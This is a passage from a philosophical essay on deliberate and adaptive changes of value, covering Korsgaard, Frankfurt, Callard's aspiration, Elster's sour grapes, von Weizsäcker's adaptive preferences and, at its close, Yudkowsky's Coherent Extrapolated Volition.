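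A faculty can fail this test, and Hume thought that reason does. He argued that if a person uses reason to estimate how reliable his reasoning is, then estimates how reliable that estimate is, and so on, each step should lower his confidence until none remains.

Korsgaard argued that a person could endorse her moral sense as a whole but reject some of its judgments. She imagined a lawyer who has studied Hume and who finds that a rich client's last will leaves everything to a worthless nephew, while an earlier will left it to medical research. The lawyer could suppress the last will without anyone finding out. The idea repels her, but by Hume's theory that is because such acts usually do harm, and this one would do good. Once she knows where the feeling comes from, it may no longer influence her.

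Korsgaard therefore applied the test to each motive as a person considers acting on it. She tied the test to what she called practical identity, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a mother, a doctor or a citizen. When a person has an impulse, she asks whether she could act on it and still fit that description. If she could not, and would rather give up almost anything than stop being that person, she has an obligation not to act on it. Marta's plan brings two such descriptions into conflict, since she thinks of herself as a successful professional and would like to think of herself as a good neighbour.

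### Values that approve of themselves

A bad set of values can pass tests like these. Imagine a code of honour that ranks people by their loyalty to the code and treats doubt as cowardice. A man raised in it sincerely asks whether he should live by it. He uses the standards he has, and they favour the code. If someone offers him a change that would make him gentler, he finds it shameful. His endorsement is stable, but an outsider learns little from it about whether the code is good, just as a court learns little when a witness vouches for his own honesty, since a liar would do the same. Failing the test is more informative, as when a witness admits to lying and so gives the court a reason to disregard him.

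The philosopher G. A. Cohen made this objection in a reply printed in Korsgaard's book. He described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself if he failed to carry out a killing the code required. The Mafioso seems to meet every condition Korsgaard set for an obligation. Korsgaard accepted that the code does bind him in a way, but argued that further reflection would show him that he ought to give it up. She reasoned, roughly, that a person can give up any particular identity but still needs some identity, because a being who reflects needs reasons for what it does. Someone who takes any of his identities to give him reasons therefore treats his own humanity as valuable, and Korsgaard argued that he can't consistently value it only in himself.

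If the argument works, reflection leads everyone to at least one value that is more than a stable habit. The last step is the weakest, because the Mafioso might agree that he needs reasons, and that his own life therefore matters to him, without seeing why a stranger's should. To show him why, Korsgaard has to claim that people necessarily share reasons, and many philosophers who admire the rest of her theory don't accept that.

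A more modest reply is that endorsement was only supposed to identify a person's values, not to prove them good, and that the current-values standard needs nothing more. This position is consistent, but it implies that the man of honour is right, by that standard, to refuse to become gentler.

Another reply is that self-approval counts for more when a person judges by many different values. The man of honour may also love his children, want to know the truth and dislike seeing people hurt. If he judges the code by these too, it may fail. So one can test a value against each of the person's other values and count how many of these tests it passes. Passing gives a value some support, but a code gets none if its followers have first learned from it to distrust everything else they care about.

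The willing addict raises the same problem in a more physical form, because his delight in the addiction may be one of its effects. Suppose that a dealer drugged him in secret and that the drug produces both the craving and the approval of it. By the values he had beforehand, this was a disaster. When the craving later starts to fade and he deliberately renews it, the renewal is not bad by any value he still has. The repaired claim is true of him, and it protects him from nothing. (Frankfurt considers an addict whom someone else has deliberately addicted, but only to ask who is responsible. He thinks both men can be fully responsible, as two people are who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment.)

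One could ask the addict to consider where his approval came from. If he learned about the dealer and was horrified, he would stop endorsing his desires, but he might be grateful instead. One could ask him when he feels no craving, as Watson's definition suggests, but if the drug works all the time, there is no such moment. Or one could go by what he would have endorsed before the addiction. Pettigrew points out that this would also disqualify new parents, many of whom did not previously endorse the preferences they now have. But if a person only needs to endorse his preferences while he has them, the addict meets that requirement.

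The fact that the addict's approval has a cause is also not enough to discredit it, since every approval has one. A stronger objection is that the drug would have made him approve of whatever it did to him, so his approval is no evidence that his life is good. But parental love is also fairly insensitive to the child's merits, and few people think parents should distrust it. Most of us treat the two cases differently because we already think that loving a child is worthwhile and living for a drug is not. Writers who want to avoid relying on that judgement often appeal to the addict's idealised values. A similar doubt arises, without any drug, about the approval of people whom hardship has taught to want very little.

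### Experiments on the true self

Some accounts of temptation that Pettigrew surveys appeal to a true self instead of choosing between orders of desire. On these accounts, if someone meant to stop playing a computer game at midnight but then wants to keep playing, the new desire doesn't come from his true self, so he should ignore it. These accounts need a way to tell which desires come from the true self.

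Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how people decide this about others. In their first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one brand of computer to another. They chose whether each change came from the person's true self (the deepest part of him), from a surface self he had picked up from society, or from neither. They were more likely to say that changes for the better came from the true self.

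Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this study and the next with 803 Americans. Each participant saw four changes for the better and four for the worse, and on average attributed 2.72 of the good changes and 2.14 of the bad ones to the true self. In the item on alcoholism, 267 of the people who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self and 133 to the surface self. Of those who read about a change for the worse, 139 chose the true self and 238 the surface self. The pattern had exceptions. Answers did not clearly differ between someone who became a better romantic partner and someone who became a worse one, and more people saw the true self in a boss who got worse than in one who improved.

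The next study tested whether the observer's own values matter. The original had 201 participants, who read about changes that liberals would tend to welcome, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and others that conservatives would tend to welcome, such as from atheist to religious or from gay to straight. They rated how far each change had brought out something that was always deep within the person. Lee and Feldman used a nine-point scale and found these averages:

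| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in the changes they approved of. In the original study, this effect accounted for about 4 per cent of the relevant variation in the ratings, with a margin of error reaching down to zero. In the replication, it accounted for about 35 per cent. The direction of the effect now looks secure for Americans who answer online surveys. Conservatives also rated the changes classed as liberal fairly high, perhaps because they would welcome some of them too, such as becoming generous after being greedy.

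These participants were judging strangers, so the results don't show that people find their own true selves in the same way. But they matter whenever a doctor, a judge or a friend has to decide whether someone's change of heart is really his. Asking what he values, instead of what his true self is, may not help. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) report in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that people's moral judgements also affect what they think another person values, and whether they think he has shown weakness of will.

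A defender of endorsement can reply that Frankfurt's test doesn't depend on observers, because whether a man has a second-order volition is a fact about him that liberals and conservatives can get right or wrong. That keeps the test neutral, but the defender then has to accept its results. Knobe has written about Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement whose attraction to men conflicted with his religious convictions. Knobe observes that people's views of Pierpont's real self will depend on whether they think a gay life is valuable. In The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), a collection of responses, Noah Millman bets that Pierpont would say the real him is the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression are his own.

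If Millman is right, Pierpont's current values don't settle whether a pill that removed the attraction would be good or bad. But suppose he wanted without reservation to be rid of it. His desires would then have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, and the pill would pass the test as easily as the injections do. Anyone who would help the addict but hesitate to help Pierpont would therefore need a reason that concerns drugs and love rather than the structure of the desires.

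## Learning to love music

An addict who hates his craving knows which desire he wants to lose, but someone who wants to gain a value often can't say much about what she would be gaining. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people in this position. One of its main examples is a student who takes a music class because she doesn't yet properly value classical music and wants to.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Brad wants a good grade and would gladly get it without learning why people value music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would turn down a shortcut that left her as indifferent to music as before. She promises herself chocolate for getting through a symphony, and she daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates the music. A person who already valued music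 wouldn't need these incentives.

Jane may sincerely believe that music is one of the great human achievements. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) distinguishes this belief from valuing music, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. To value something, a person must also respond to it emotionally, see it as giving her reasons to act, and feel that these responses are appropriate. Callard's mother values opera, so it would make sense for her to travel to Bayreuth at great expense to hear it. Callard herself only believes that opera is valuable, so people who know her would be mystified if she made the same trip.

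### Callard's dilemma

It is hard to explain how Jane could bring about this change herself. *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Callard (2018), presents the difficulty as a dilemma. A new value must be either continuous or discontinuous with a person's existing values. If Jane's old values already support valuing music, she is only working out what she valued all along. If they conflict with it or are unrelated to it, nothing she cares about explains why she chose music over falconry. Her choice then looks arbitrary, and the change seems to be something that happens to her. Callard adapted the dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that moral responsibility is impossible.

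The claim that a deliberate change of values can't be bad by current values assumes that people always use their existing values to choose new ones, which is the first half of this dilemma. Callard accepts that they often do, and calls this self-cultivation. She was once a vegetarian, and when she visited her family in Hungary she kept refusing the meat they had cooked. She decided that a good guest would eat and enjoy it, so she set out to change her habits and tastes. She chose these changes based on her commitment to hospitality, which stayed the same throughout.

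Callard's case fits the claim well, but it is barely a value change, because she wanted to like meat only to be a good guest. Jane, by contrast, wants to value music for its own sake. Callard calls Jane's kind of change aspiration, and argues that it is neither self-cultivation nor something that merely happens to a person.

### Proleptic reasons

According to Callard, Jane acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. In *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Callard explained that such a reason has two "faces". The distal face belongs to the person Jane hopes to become. If someone asks why she is taking the class, she can say that classical music has intrinsic value, but her answer will sound a little hollow because she can't add much to it. The proximate face consists of things that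 already appeal to her and that she may be embarrassed to mention. For example, people she admires are taking the class, or she fantasizes about a richer life with music in it.

Callard argues that the value of music and the grade are two sides of one reason. If Jane cited only the value of music, she would be claiming to love it more than she does, and if she cited only the grade, she would sound like Brad. Treating them as two separate reasons would imply that she already loves music, which would make it odd for her to take a class in how to appreciate it.

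If Callard is right, an intentional change of values doesn't have to be justified by the values a person already holds. Another of her characters, Bill, has never cared for classical music, but he takes a class, listens to a piece every night and subscribes to the symphony. None of this helps with anything else he values, and it uses up time and money he could have spent on his other projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he rates that loss at −4 and the occasional pleasant evening at 1, and thinks he has an even chance of coming to love music. Since he doesn't yet care about music, that chance adds nothing to the total of −3, so by the expected-utility rule he should not go ahead. He would have to value becoming a music lover at more than 6 already, because an even chance of something worth 6 would only cancel the loss. If he goes ahead anyway, he deliberately makes a change that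 is bad by his current values, and he may still be acting quite sensibly.

A defender of the claim will say that Bill's hunch about music should be included in the sum. But it is hard to give the hunch a number, because Bill thinks something in music is worth caring about without knowing what it is or how much it would matter to him. If he succeeds in learning to love music, he will be better able to judge.

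His later self can also judge the effort a failure. Callard began a doctorate in classics in her early twenties, when she could see just enough good in a classicist's life to want to learn more. She later remembered feeling grateful to the generations of scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and responsible for passing the texts on. She could hardly have named these rewards beforehand. But she left for philosophy, and now calls her career as a classicist "brief and doomed". Her appreciation of the rewards and her verdict on the career both draw on things she learned along the way.

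Callard's account has an advantage over Paul's suggestion that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. As Callard points out, wanting to discover this is as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child. A proleptic reason is more specific, because Jane is trying to learn the value of music in particular.

### Giang and his friend Gail

Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, has a clearer idea of the values he wants to end up with. He values seriousness in books, films, work and conversation. He sees no value in frivolity and can't understand why anyone does. He has a dry wit and could enjoy joking with his friends, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually come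 to match hers.

By Giang's present values, this change is an improvement if he ranks changing above staying the same. It is merely permissible if he values the two equally or has no ranking between them. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people's preferences probably lack some rankings, and that acquiring a preference where one had none is itself a preference change. If Giang has never compared being himself with being more like Gail, the change is neither better nor worse by his present values than staying the same.

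Taken alone, Giang's love of seriousness counts against the plan, because the plan would lead to more evenings that he now considers wasted. His higher-order desire to have somewhat different preferences counts in its favour. If that desire matters more to him than the seriousness he would lose, the change is good by his values as a whole. Pettigrew doesn't say in his description how much the desire matters to Giang. He does say that Giang has no wish to give up his preference for seriousness, which suggests that Giang would accept only a small loss.

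How to classify Giang's case depends on why he envies Gail. If he wants her ease with people, frivolity is only a means to that, and he is cultivating himself in Callard's sense. But he may suspect that Gail sees something worthwhile in fooling around that he has missed. He is then more like Jane, because he can say how frivolous he wants to be but not what is good about it.

The contrast between Jane and Brad suggests a way to tell what Giang wants. Suppose that after a year with Gail, he is popular and tells excellent jokes, but privately still thinks they are a waste of time. He would be satisfied with that if he was after the social benefits, but disappointed if he wanted to value frivolity itself. In the second case, the values he started with gave him a reason to try, but he couldn't tell from them what he would find, so they support the attempt more clearly than the result.

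### Whether a vague value is enough

Callard's critics doubt that explaining Jane's case requires a special kind of reason. They say she must already value music a little, and that this weak value can lead her to the stronger one, just as hospitality led Callard to eat meat. Callard anticipated this objection and replied that an aspirant's early appreciation supports her about as well as "the spongy mud of a swamp" supports someone standing in it. She conceded that this metaphor needs an argument behind it.

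One of her arguments is that a desire gives a person a reason to satisfy it, but not to strengthen it. If Jane wants to hear one symphony a month, she has a reason to go and hear one, but that desire gives her no reason to try to become someone who wants to hear ten.

Katsafanas answers with his own experience of running. He once hated it, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He deliberately tried to enjoy the running itself. As he got fitter, it hurt less, and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as holding a steady course despite the pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. No single desire explains the change, but Katsafanas sees no reason to expect one to. He had enough reason to run at every stage, and he gained more reasons as he went on.

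He also doesn't think it matters that Jane can't say much about the value of music. People arguing with a friend often don't know all their motives either, but they still act intentionally. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she would like to know why.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, makes a similar criticism of the two faces. The proximate face is a reason Jane has, and the distal face is a reason she doesn't have yet. Combining them doesn't explain the partial grasp she has now. Wolfson thinks "I hope to get more out of this than I can see at present" is an ordinary reason for taking a class. He also complains that Callard's music student seems to respect music without wanting to listen to it. A more believable student would have heard something that moved her and wanted more.

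Callard's main reply to this kind of objection is the example of a liberal arts education. Many of her students had never heard of philosophy before they arrived at university, and some leave caring about it deeply. Unlike customers, they don't already want what they're getting, but they aren't like small children whose teachers decide what they should become, because nobody else can do the work for them.

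This example shows that people can help to bring about values they did not foresee. But a student who had never heard of philosophy can't have enrolled in order to value it. At most, she intended to find something worth caring about, and her existing values may well have endorsed that. The philosopher David Schmidtz calls such an aim a maieutic end, which is an end achieved by acquiring other ends. His example is Kate, who wants to do something with her life and decides to become a surgeon. Callard asks how Kate gets from the general aim to medicine. Kate could choose it at random, or merely as a means to satisfying desires she already has. Callard thinks she must instead gradually come to see what is good about medicine. People often do come to value things this way, but Katsafanas could accept that without adding a new kind of reason.

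The critics are probably right that ordinary reasons can explain Jane's choice. But this gives little support to the claim about deliberate change. Katsafanas had good reasons for each run, but those reasons changed as he did, so his account shows only stepwise endorsement, as with Gandhi's pills. Someone with a faint liking for music can also have good reason to take an evening class without approving of everything the class may lead to. Suppose Jane ends up spending every weekend at the opera and rarely seeing her old friends. Her initial liking for music didn't lead her to approve of that, and her affection for her friends would have led her to oppose it.

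### Aspiring to be a gangster

A young man who admires the local gangsters could be in much the same position as Jane. He senses something fine in their loyalty and nerve, can't explain it, and hopes to understand it by spending time with them. Callard said in an interview that she had at first expected her account to cover cases like this. But whenever she tried to describe an aspiring gangster, the story worked equally well as one about ambition, in which someone pursues things he already wants, such as money and power. She concluded that we count people as aspiring only if we think what they are moving towards is good. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, explains that this is because aspiration is a kind of learning, and nobody can learn a value that isn't there.

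Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, thinks this makes the account too moralistic. Her counterexample is the rock band Motörhead, whose singer said they would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. They could work towards that by turning up their amplifiers and practising until they could play faster. It may be hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest band, but Thomason thinks it is worth trying to explain without turning it into a moral good. Wolfson goes further and sees no obvious problem with calling the Mafia's code of silence a value, if a value is simply something a person cares about and organises his life around.

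Callard can reserve the word "aspiration" for good ends, but the young man can't use her definition to tell whether he is aspiring. He and Jane both act on a partial grasp of something they hope to understand better, and both think it is good. If only Jane is right, the difference lies in what music and organised crime are worth. Callard therefore relies on a standard independent of anyone's values, since the young man, once a gangster, may be as pleased with the result as Jane is with hers. Without the restriction to good ends, her account still describes how people can deliberately acquire new values, including terrible ones.

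### How far to trust the later self

If Jane comes to love music, she will probably be glad she took the class. But the addict whom a dealer secretly drugged was delighted too, so her gladness doesn't prove much. It may not even show that she has learned to value music. Thomason describes a beginner at yoga who can't tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, perhaps because she thinks she ought to be the kind of person who likes yoga. Callard distinguishes trying from pretending, but at first the beginner and her friends may be unable to tell which she is doing.

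Hindsight can also make an unplanned change look deliberate. Thomason imagines someone who starts exercising early because she has no other free time. She begins to wake early on other days too, gets more work done and notices that she is in a better mood. When somebody calls her a morning person, she is surprised to find that it's true. She can now explain what is good about mornings as well as someone who set out to love them, so her understanding doesn't show that she changed on purpose.

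Still, Jane's approval is better evidence than the drugged man's, because she could easily have ended up disliking music. Plenty of people take a class like hers and still don't care for symphonies. Jane can also drop the class if it isn't working, which, as Wolfson notes, is very different from having a child and finding that parenthood doesn't suit you. She can point to things in a symphony that she used to miss, and someone who knows music better can check whether she is hearing them. But an experienced gangster could also explain what he missed as a beginner, and his older colleagues could confirm it.

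## The fox who decides not to want the grapes

Jane could learn to love music because she could take classes and go to concerts. People also stop wanting things they can't have, sometimes on purpose. *Sour Grapes*, by the social theorist Jon Elster (1983), compares deliberate and unintended changes of this kind. It starts from the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are too green to eat. A utilitarian who judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he expects never to have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him.

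Elster contrasted the fox with the Stoics, ancient philosophers who tried to rid themselves of desires they couldn't count on satisfying. A Stoic admits that the grapes are sweet and that he can't have them, then works on wanting them less. Elster called this character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, collects the differences Elster saw. The fox's preference changes "behind the back" of the fox, under the influence of his drives, whereas the Stoic's follows from a higher-order desire about what sort of person to be. The fox also thinks less of what he can't have, and he tends to go too far, despising the grapes when he only needed to stop wanting them. The Stoic can stop at the right point and learn to think more of what he has.

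Elster thought autonomy requires a person to be the source of her own desires, much as good judgement requires her to base her beliefs on the evidence. The Stoic meets this standard because he chose his new preference. Elster even thought it right to explain freedom partly as "the ability to accept and embrace the inevitable", in a passage quoted in Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). His view is an early version of the idea that intention makes a change of values acceptable. It is narrower than the claim that a deliberate change can't be bad by current values, because it concerns only whether the new preference is the person's own, and the Stoic may still have lost something he valued.

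### Telling the fox from the Stoic

Colburn argues that none of Elster's contrasts between the fox and the Stoic correctly separates changes that threaten autonomy from those that don't. Elster called the fox's change "purely causal", but the Stoic's has causes too. The fox is unaware of what is happening to him, but people are also unaware of how they come to feel hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. Whether a higher-order desire controls the change doesn't settle the matter either. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife, brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Friedman thought the wife would be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to revise the higher-order desire.

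Colburn adds that the wife may want to be obedient because her society offers so little to independent women. Her higher-order desire would then itself be a case of sour grapes. If she deliberately gets rid of her reluctance, she has planned her character in Elster's sense, and the change is good by the desire that guided it, but the lack of alternatives produced that desire.

Colburn proposes testing instead whether an influence on someone's preferences is covert, meaning that it can explain them only if it stays hidden from her. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, the audience may want some in the interval and think they want it because it tastes good. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find another reason for wanting it or regard the desire as an intrusion. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour while admitting that he thinks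 so only because they are out of reach. The Stoic, by contrast, can say openly that he stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them.

This is better than asking whether the person intended the change, because many changes are only half intended. Breakey mentions people who burn old photographs or tell themselves to make the best of things. They have no plan to improve themselves, but they could explain what they are doing without undoing its effect.

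In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) looks at the result instead of the process, and argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox lowers his opinion of one bunch of grapes but keeps his general reasons for liking grapes, which still favour that bunch. A character planner can change the reasons as well. According to Colburn, David Zimmerman objected that Bovens concentrates on what the preferences are about and so overlooks important kinds of adaptation. Coherence is also a poor safeguard for the obedient wife, because the more thoroughly she trains herself, the more coherent her preferences will be.

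### Giving up medicine

Suppose Nadia has wanted to be a doctor since childhood, and her government closes the medical schools to women. She decides to stop wanting to be one. She gives away her textbooks, sees less of the friends who went abroad to study, and puts her effort into her garden and her job at a bakery. She has no false beliefs about medicine or the ban.

Suppose that, by the values she has when she begins the training, a career in medicine is worth 10, a life spent longing for one is worth 2, and a contented life without the longing is worth 5. While the ban lasts, the training improves her prospects from 2 to 5, so it is a good choice by those values. The contented life is still a defeat by the same values, because without the ban she could have had 10, but she can blame the government for that shortfall rather than her training.

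But the training has a drawback if the ban might end. Suppose the schools will reopen soon with probability p, and will otherwise stay closed for good. If Nadia keeps her wish, her prospects are worth 2(1 − p) + 10p = 2 + 8p. If she gets rid of it, she will stay in her garden whatever happens, which is worth 5. She should keep the wish if p is greater than 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. If she puts the chance at 20 per cent, keeping it is worth only 3.6, and she is right to train herself. If the schools then reopen, she is worse off by 5 according to the values she used to decide, but she feels no loss.

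A woman who had only told herself that doctors are dull and overworked might do better than Nadia. In Breakey's reading of Elster's examples, people come to dislike what they can't have, but they still want it underneath and drop the dislike as soon as they can have it. Such a woman could be among the first to apply when the schools reopened. This is Breakey's interpretation, not an experimental finding. If he is right, deliberate changes can be more dangerous than the fox's kind because they change the underlying desire. They may also help keep the ban in place, because if every woman in Nadia's position trained herself as she did, nobody would be left to demand that the schools reopen.

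Zimmerman thought Elster's view couldn't distinguish character planning from this kind of resignation. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, Zimmerman (2003) argues that someone who intentionally resigns herself to oppression can compromise her autonomy just as the fox does. Colburn's test doesn't explain why her autonomy would be compromised, since nothing about Nadia's reasons is hidden from her. But Colburn says only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, not sufficient, so something else could be wrong.

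Nadia's case may be troubling because somebody wrongfully took away her alternatives, rather than because of anything in her mind. A painter who lost her sight might train herself to stop wanting to paint by exactly the same methods, and few people would think her less autonomous for it. If the wrongful loss of alternatives is what makes Nadia's case troubling, neither her intention nor the way she carried out the change settles whether it is acceptable.

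Pettigrew asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of the selves that make up her life. If it belongs to the whole person, Nadia is directing her own life. If it belongs to each self, the older Nadia has preferences that someone else chose for her, and from her point of view the younger Nadia's intention is an outside influence. Selves might be autonomous at particular times and persons over a lifetime, but Pettigrew replies that a self may last for years, and that we would still need to know which kind of autonomy matters more when they conflict. He leaves the problem open. Elster's argument depends on autonomy belonging to the whole person, because he says that the source of the Stoic's change lies within the person.

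### Whether her contentment should count

The older Nadia is happy, and a friend would be cruel to keep reminding her of medicine. Breakey lists several ways hopeless wishes make people miserable: failure disappoints them, they worry about things they can't control, the wanting is itself uncomfortable, and it gets in the way of desires they could satisfy.

In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner defended many adapted preferences against Elster. He argued that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however she acquired it. Breakey supports him with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, she loves the game and would feel a real loss if anyone stopped her playing. Her parents' behaviour is no reason to take tennis away from her.

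By Bruckner's test, Nadia's contentment also deserves respect, since she can remember why she gave up medicine and still approve of her life. But she may approve only because of what changed her, like the drugged addict who delights in his addiction.

Pettigrew imagines a more sinister version of the campaign that persuades people like Ines to have children. The government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child, and he is glad of it afterwards, even when he learns of the methods. The government still seems to have violated his autonomy. In terms of Colburn's idea of covert influence, Pettigrew's decision to adopt had a hidden explanation, but he can now explain his love by pointing to the child. So Elster could be right about how the decision came about, and Bruckner about the resulting preference.

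Nadia's friends should probably accept her contentment, but the government can't use it to defend the ban. Breakey similarly accepts that an adapted preference can be authoritative for the person who has it, but warns against giving it certain roles in politics.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wants a standard that doesn't depend on what people have come to want. She proposes a list of things every society should make possible for its members, including health, education and a say in politics. People may decline these opportunities, but a government may not withhold them on the grounds that nobody is asking for them. On this view, Nadia can stay in her garden, but the schools must still admit her. Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. As Breakey notes, she thinks people are better off for outgrowing a childhood wish to fly. Using her list, she can say that Nadia's change is worse than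 that one, even if both changes leave people equally content.

An outside standard can make it easy to look down on the people it is supposed to help. The philosopher Serene Khader, who wrote a 2011 book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, keeps a standard of human flourishing but objects to treating people who fall short of it as unable to choose for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may respect herself and may accept the smaller share because she can't afford to leave the household. Someone who assumes that her values are distorted will offer her lessons in self-respect when she needs an income. Khader wants outsiders to treat their judgement of the woman's values as only a suspicion, and to work out with her what she values and what she would choose in better conditions.

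Khader's advice suits Nadia well, because Nadia could explain what she did and why, and she can be wronged without being confused. But Khader also expects that people will usually choose what is basically good for them once their conditions improve, and someone who has thoroughly retrained her own desires might not. If Nadia still prefers her garden after a long conversation, respecting her means not forcing her to study, but her preference doesn't show that she lost nothing because of the ban.

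### Tastes that follow what people have

Economists face a general version of this problem because they usually judge an arrangement by people's preferences, which the arrangement may itself shape. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod that changes length along with the table. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) uses Elster's term "adaptive preferences" for a broad tendency to value one's actual situation more highly than one would from a different situation. Someone may then prefer Berlin while living in Berlin and Paris while living in Paris. Von Weizsäcker suggests asking whether a series of steps, each of which the person approves, leads from one to the other.

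*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) calls a person's tastes adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x while she is used to x, she would still prefer y to x once she was used to y. An improvement sequence is a series of options in which she prefers each one to the one before, judging by the tastes she acquired from that earlier option. This is stepwise endorsement, as when Gandhi accepts one pill after another.

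People who tire of whatever they have can go round in a circle and approve of every move. It seems that people with adaptive tastes could not, because whatever they leave behind loses some of its appeal. But von Weizsäcker gives a small example in which they do:

| Tastes formed by living with | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Someone who is used to A prefers B, and after switching she still prefers B to A. But she now likes C better than B, and once she is used to C, she likes A better than C. She approves of all three moves and ends up where she began, although her ranking at each stage is consistent and her tastes are adaptive throughout.

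To rule out circles, von Weizsäcker adds conditions about combinations of goods in varying amounts. In his simplest model, the only influence on a person's tastes is what she consumed in the previous period. With two goods, three conditions are enough:

- **Continuity:** a slight change in the options or in her tastes doesn't reverse a definite preference.
- **Non-satiation:** she always prefers a combination with more of everything in it.
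- **Regularity:** take all the combinations she likes exactly as much as some given one, which form a curve. If different tastes give different curves through that combination, the curves don't meet anywhere else.

With more than two goods, he also assumes, roughly, that if she would approve of going from x to z through y, she would also approve of going through some mixture of x and z. Options like A, B and C, with nothing in between, don't meet these conditions.

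Von Weizsäcker also has a simpler argument, which assumes that we can compare a person's satisfaction before and after her tastes change, and that any option satisfies her most once she is used to it. When she approves a move from x to y, then

satisfaction with x, when used to x < satisfaction with y, when used to x ≤ satisfaction with y, when used to y.

Her settled satisfaction therefore rises with every move she approves, and she can't return to a starting point where it was lower.

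Suppose Oskar eats mild food, and that his settled satisfaction would be 0 with mild, 2 with medium and 3.5 with hot. Unfamiliarity reduces his satisfaction by 1 when he moves one level and by 4 when he moves two.

| Oskar is used to | He considers | Satisfaction if he stays | Satisfaction at first if he moves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Hot | 0 | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 | Refuses |
| Mild | Medium | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Moves |
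| Medium | Hot | 2 | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 | Moves |
| Hot | Medium | 3.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Refuses |
| Hot | Mild | 3.5 | 0 − 4 = −4 | Refuses |

Oskar ends up with hot food and never goes back. That seems harmless, but the same numbers could describe a man who has one drink an evening, then three, then six. He too approves of each step and never returns to his starting point. By the tastes he began with, six drinks an evening are worse than one, so he would have refused to go straight from one to six. His choices have a consistent direction because they never circle back, but that doesn't make the direction good.

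Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying as they are, provided they don't expect it to bring them back to the start. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this believable for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for drinking or smoking. Vanberg also warns that if we treat the end of such a sequence as truly better than its beginning, an official could force people straight to the end, as a parent might force a child to practise, even though those people would refuse to make that jump themselves. Vanberg argues that respecting people's freedom to choose doesn't require a single correct ranking of where they might end up.

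Even without addiction or coercion, a person can get stuck. Von Weizsäcker accepts that when someone's settled choice depends on her initial tastes, she will very likely end up with something better than the alternatives close to it but not the best overall. Suppose Oskar would rate a cuisine three levels beyond hot at 10 once he was used to it, but there was nothing in between that he would accept. If a jump of three levels takes away 9, he would rate the new cuisine at 1 to begin with and stay with his 3.5.

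If the medical schools reopened, someone could offer Nadia small steps instead of asking whether she wanted to be a doctor. She might enjoy an evening course in anatomy, then a few hours a week at a clinic, and eventually want to study medicine again. Under von Weizsäcker's conditions, no series of approved steps would then lead her back to the garden. But the approved steps might just as well lead from medicine to the garden, and even then Nussbaum would say the schools had to admit her.

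## Asking what people would value if they knew more

When the medical schools reopen, Nadia may say that she prefers her garden. A friend might still ask what she would prefer after a month on a hospital ward, plenty of time to think, and conversations with women who never stopped hoping to study. This question is about her idealised values, and she can't answer it just by consulting her present ones.

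In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used a question like this to propose what people should build a machine far more intelligent than themselves to do, given that they might be wrong about what they want. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that in a sense Fred wants box B, and calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision.

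Fred lacks only one fact. To cover harder cases, Yudkowsky proposed that the machine start from what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

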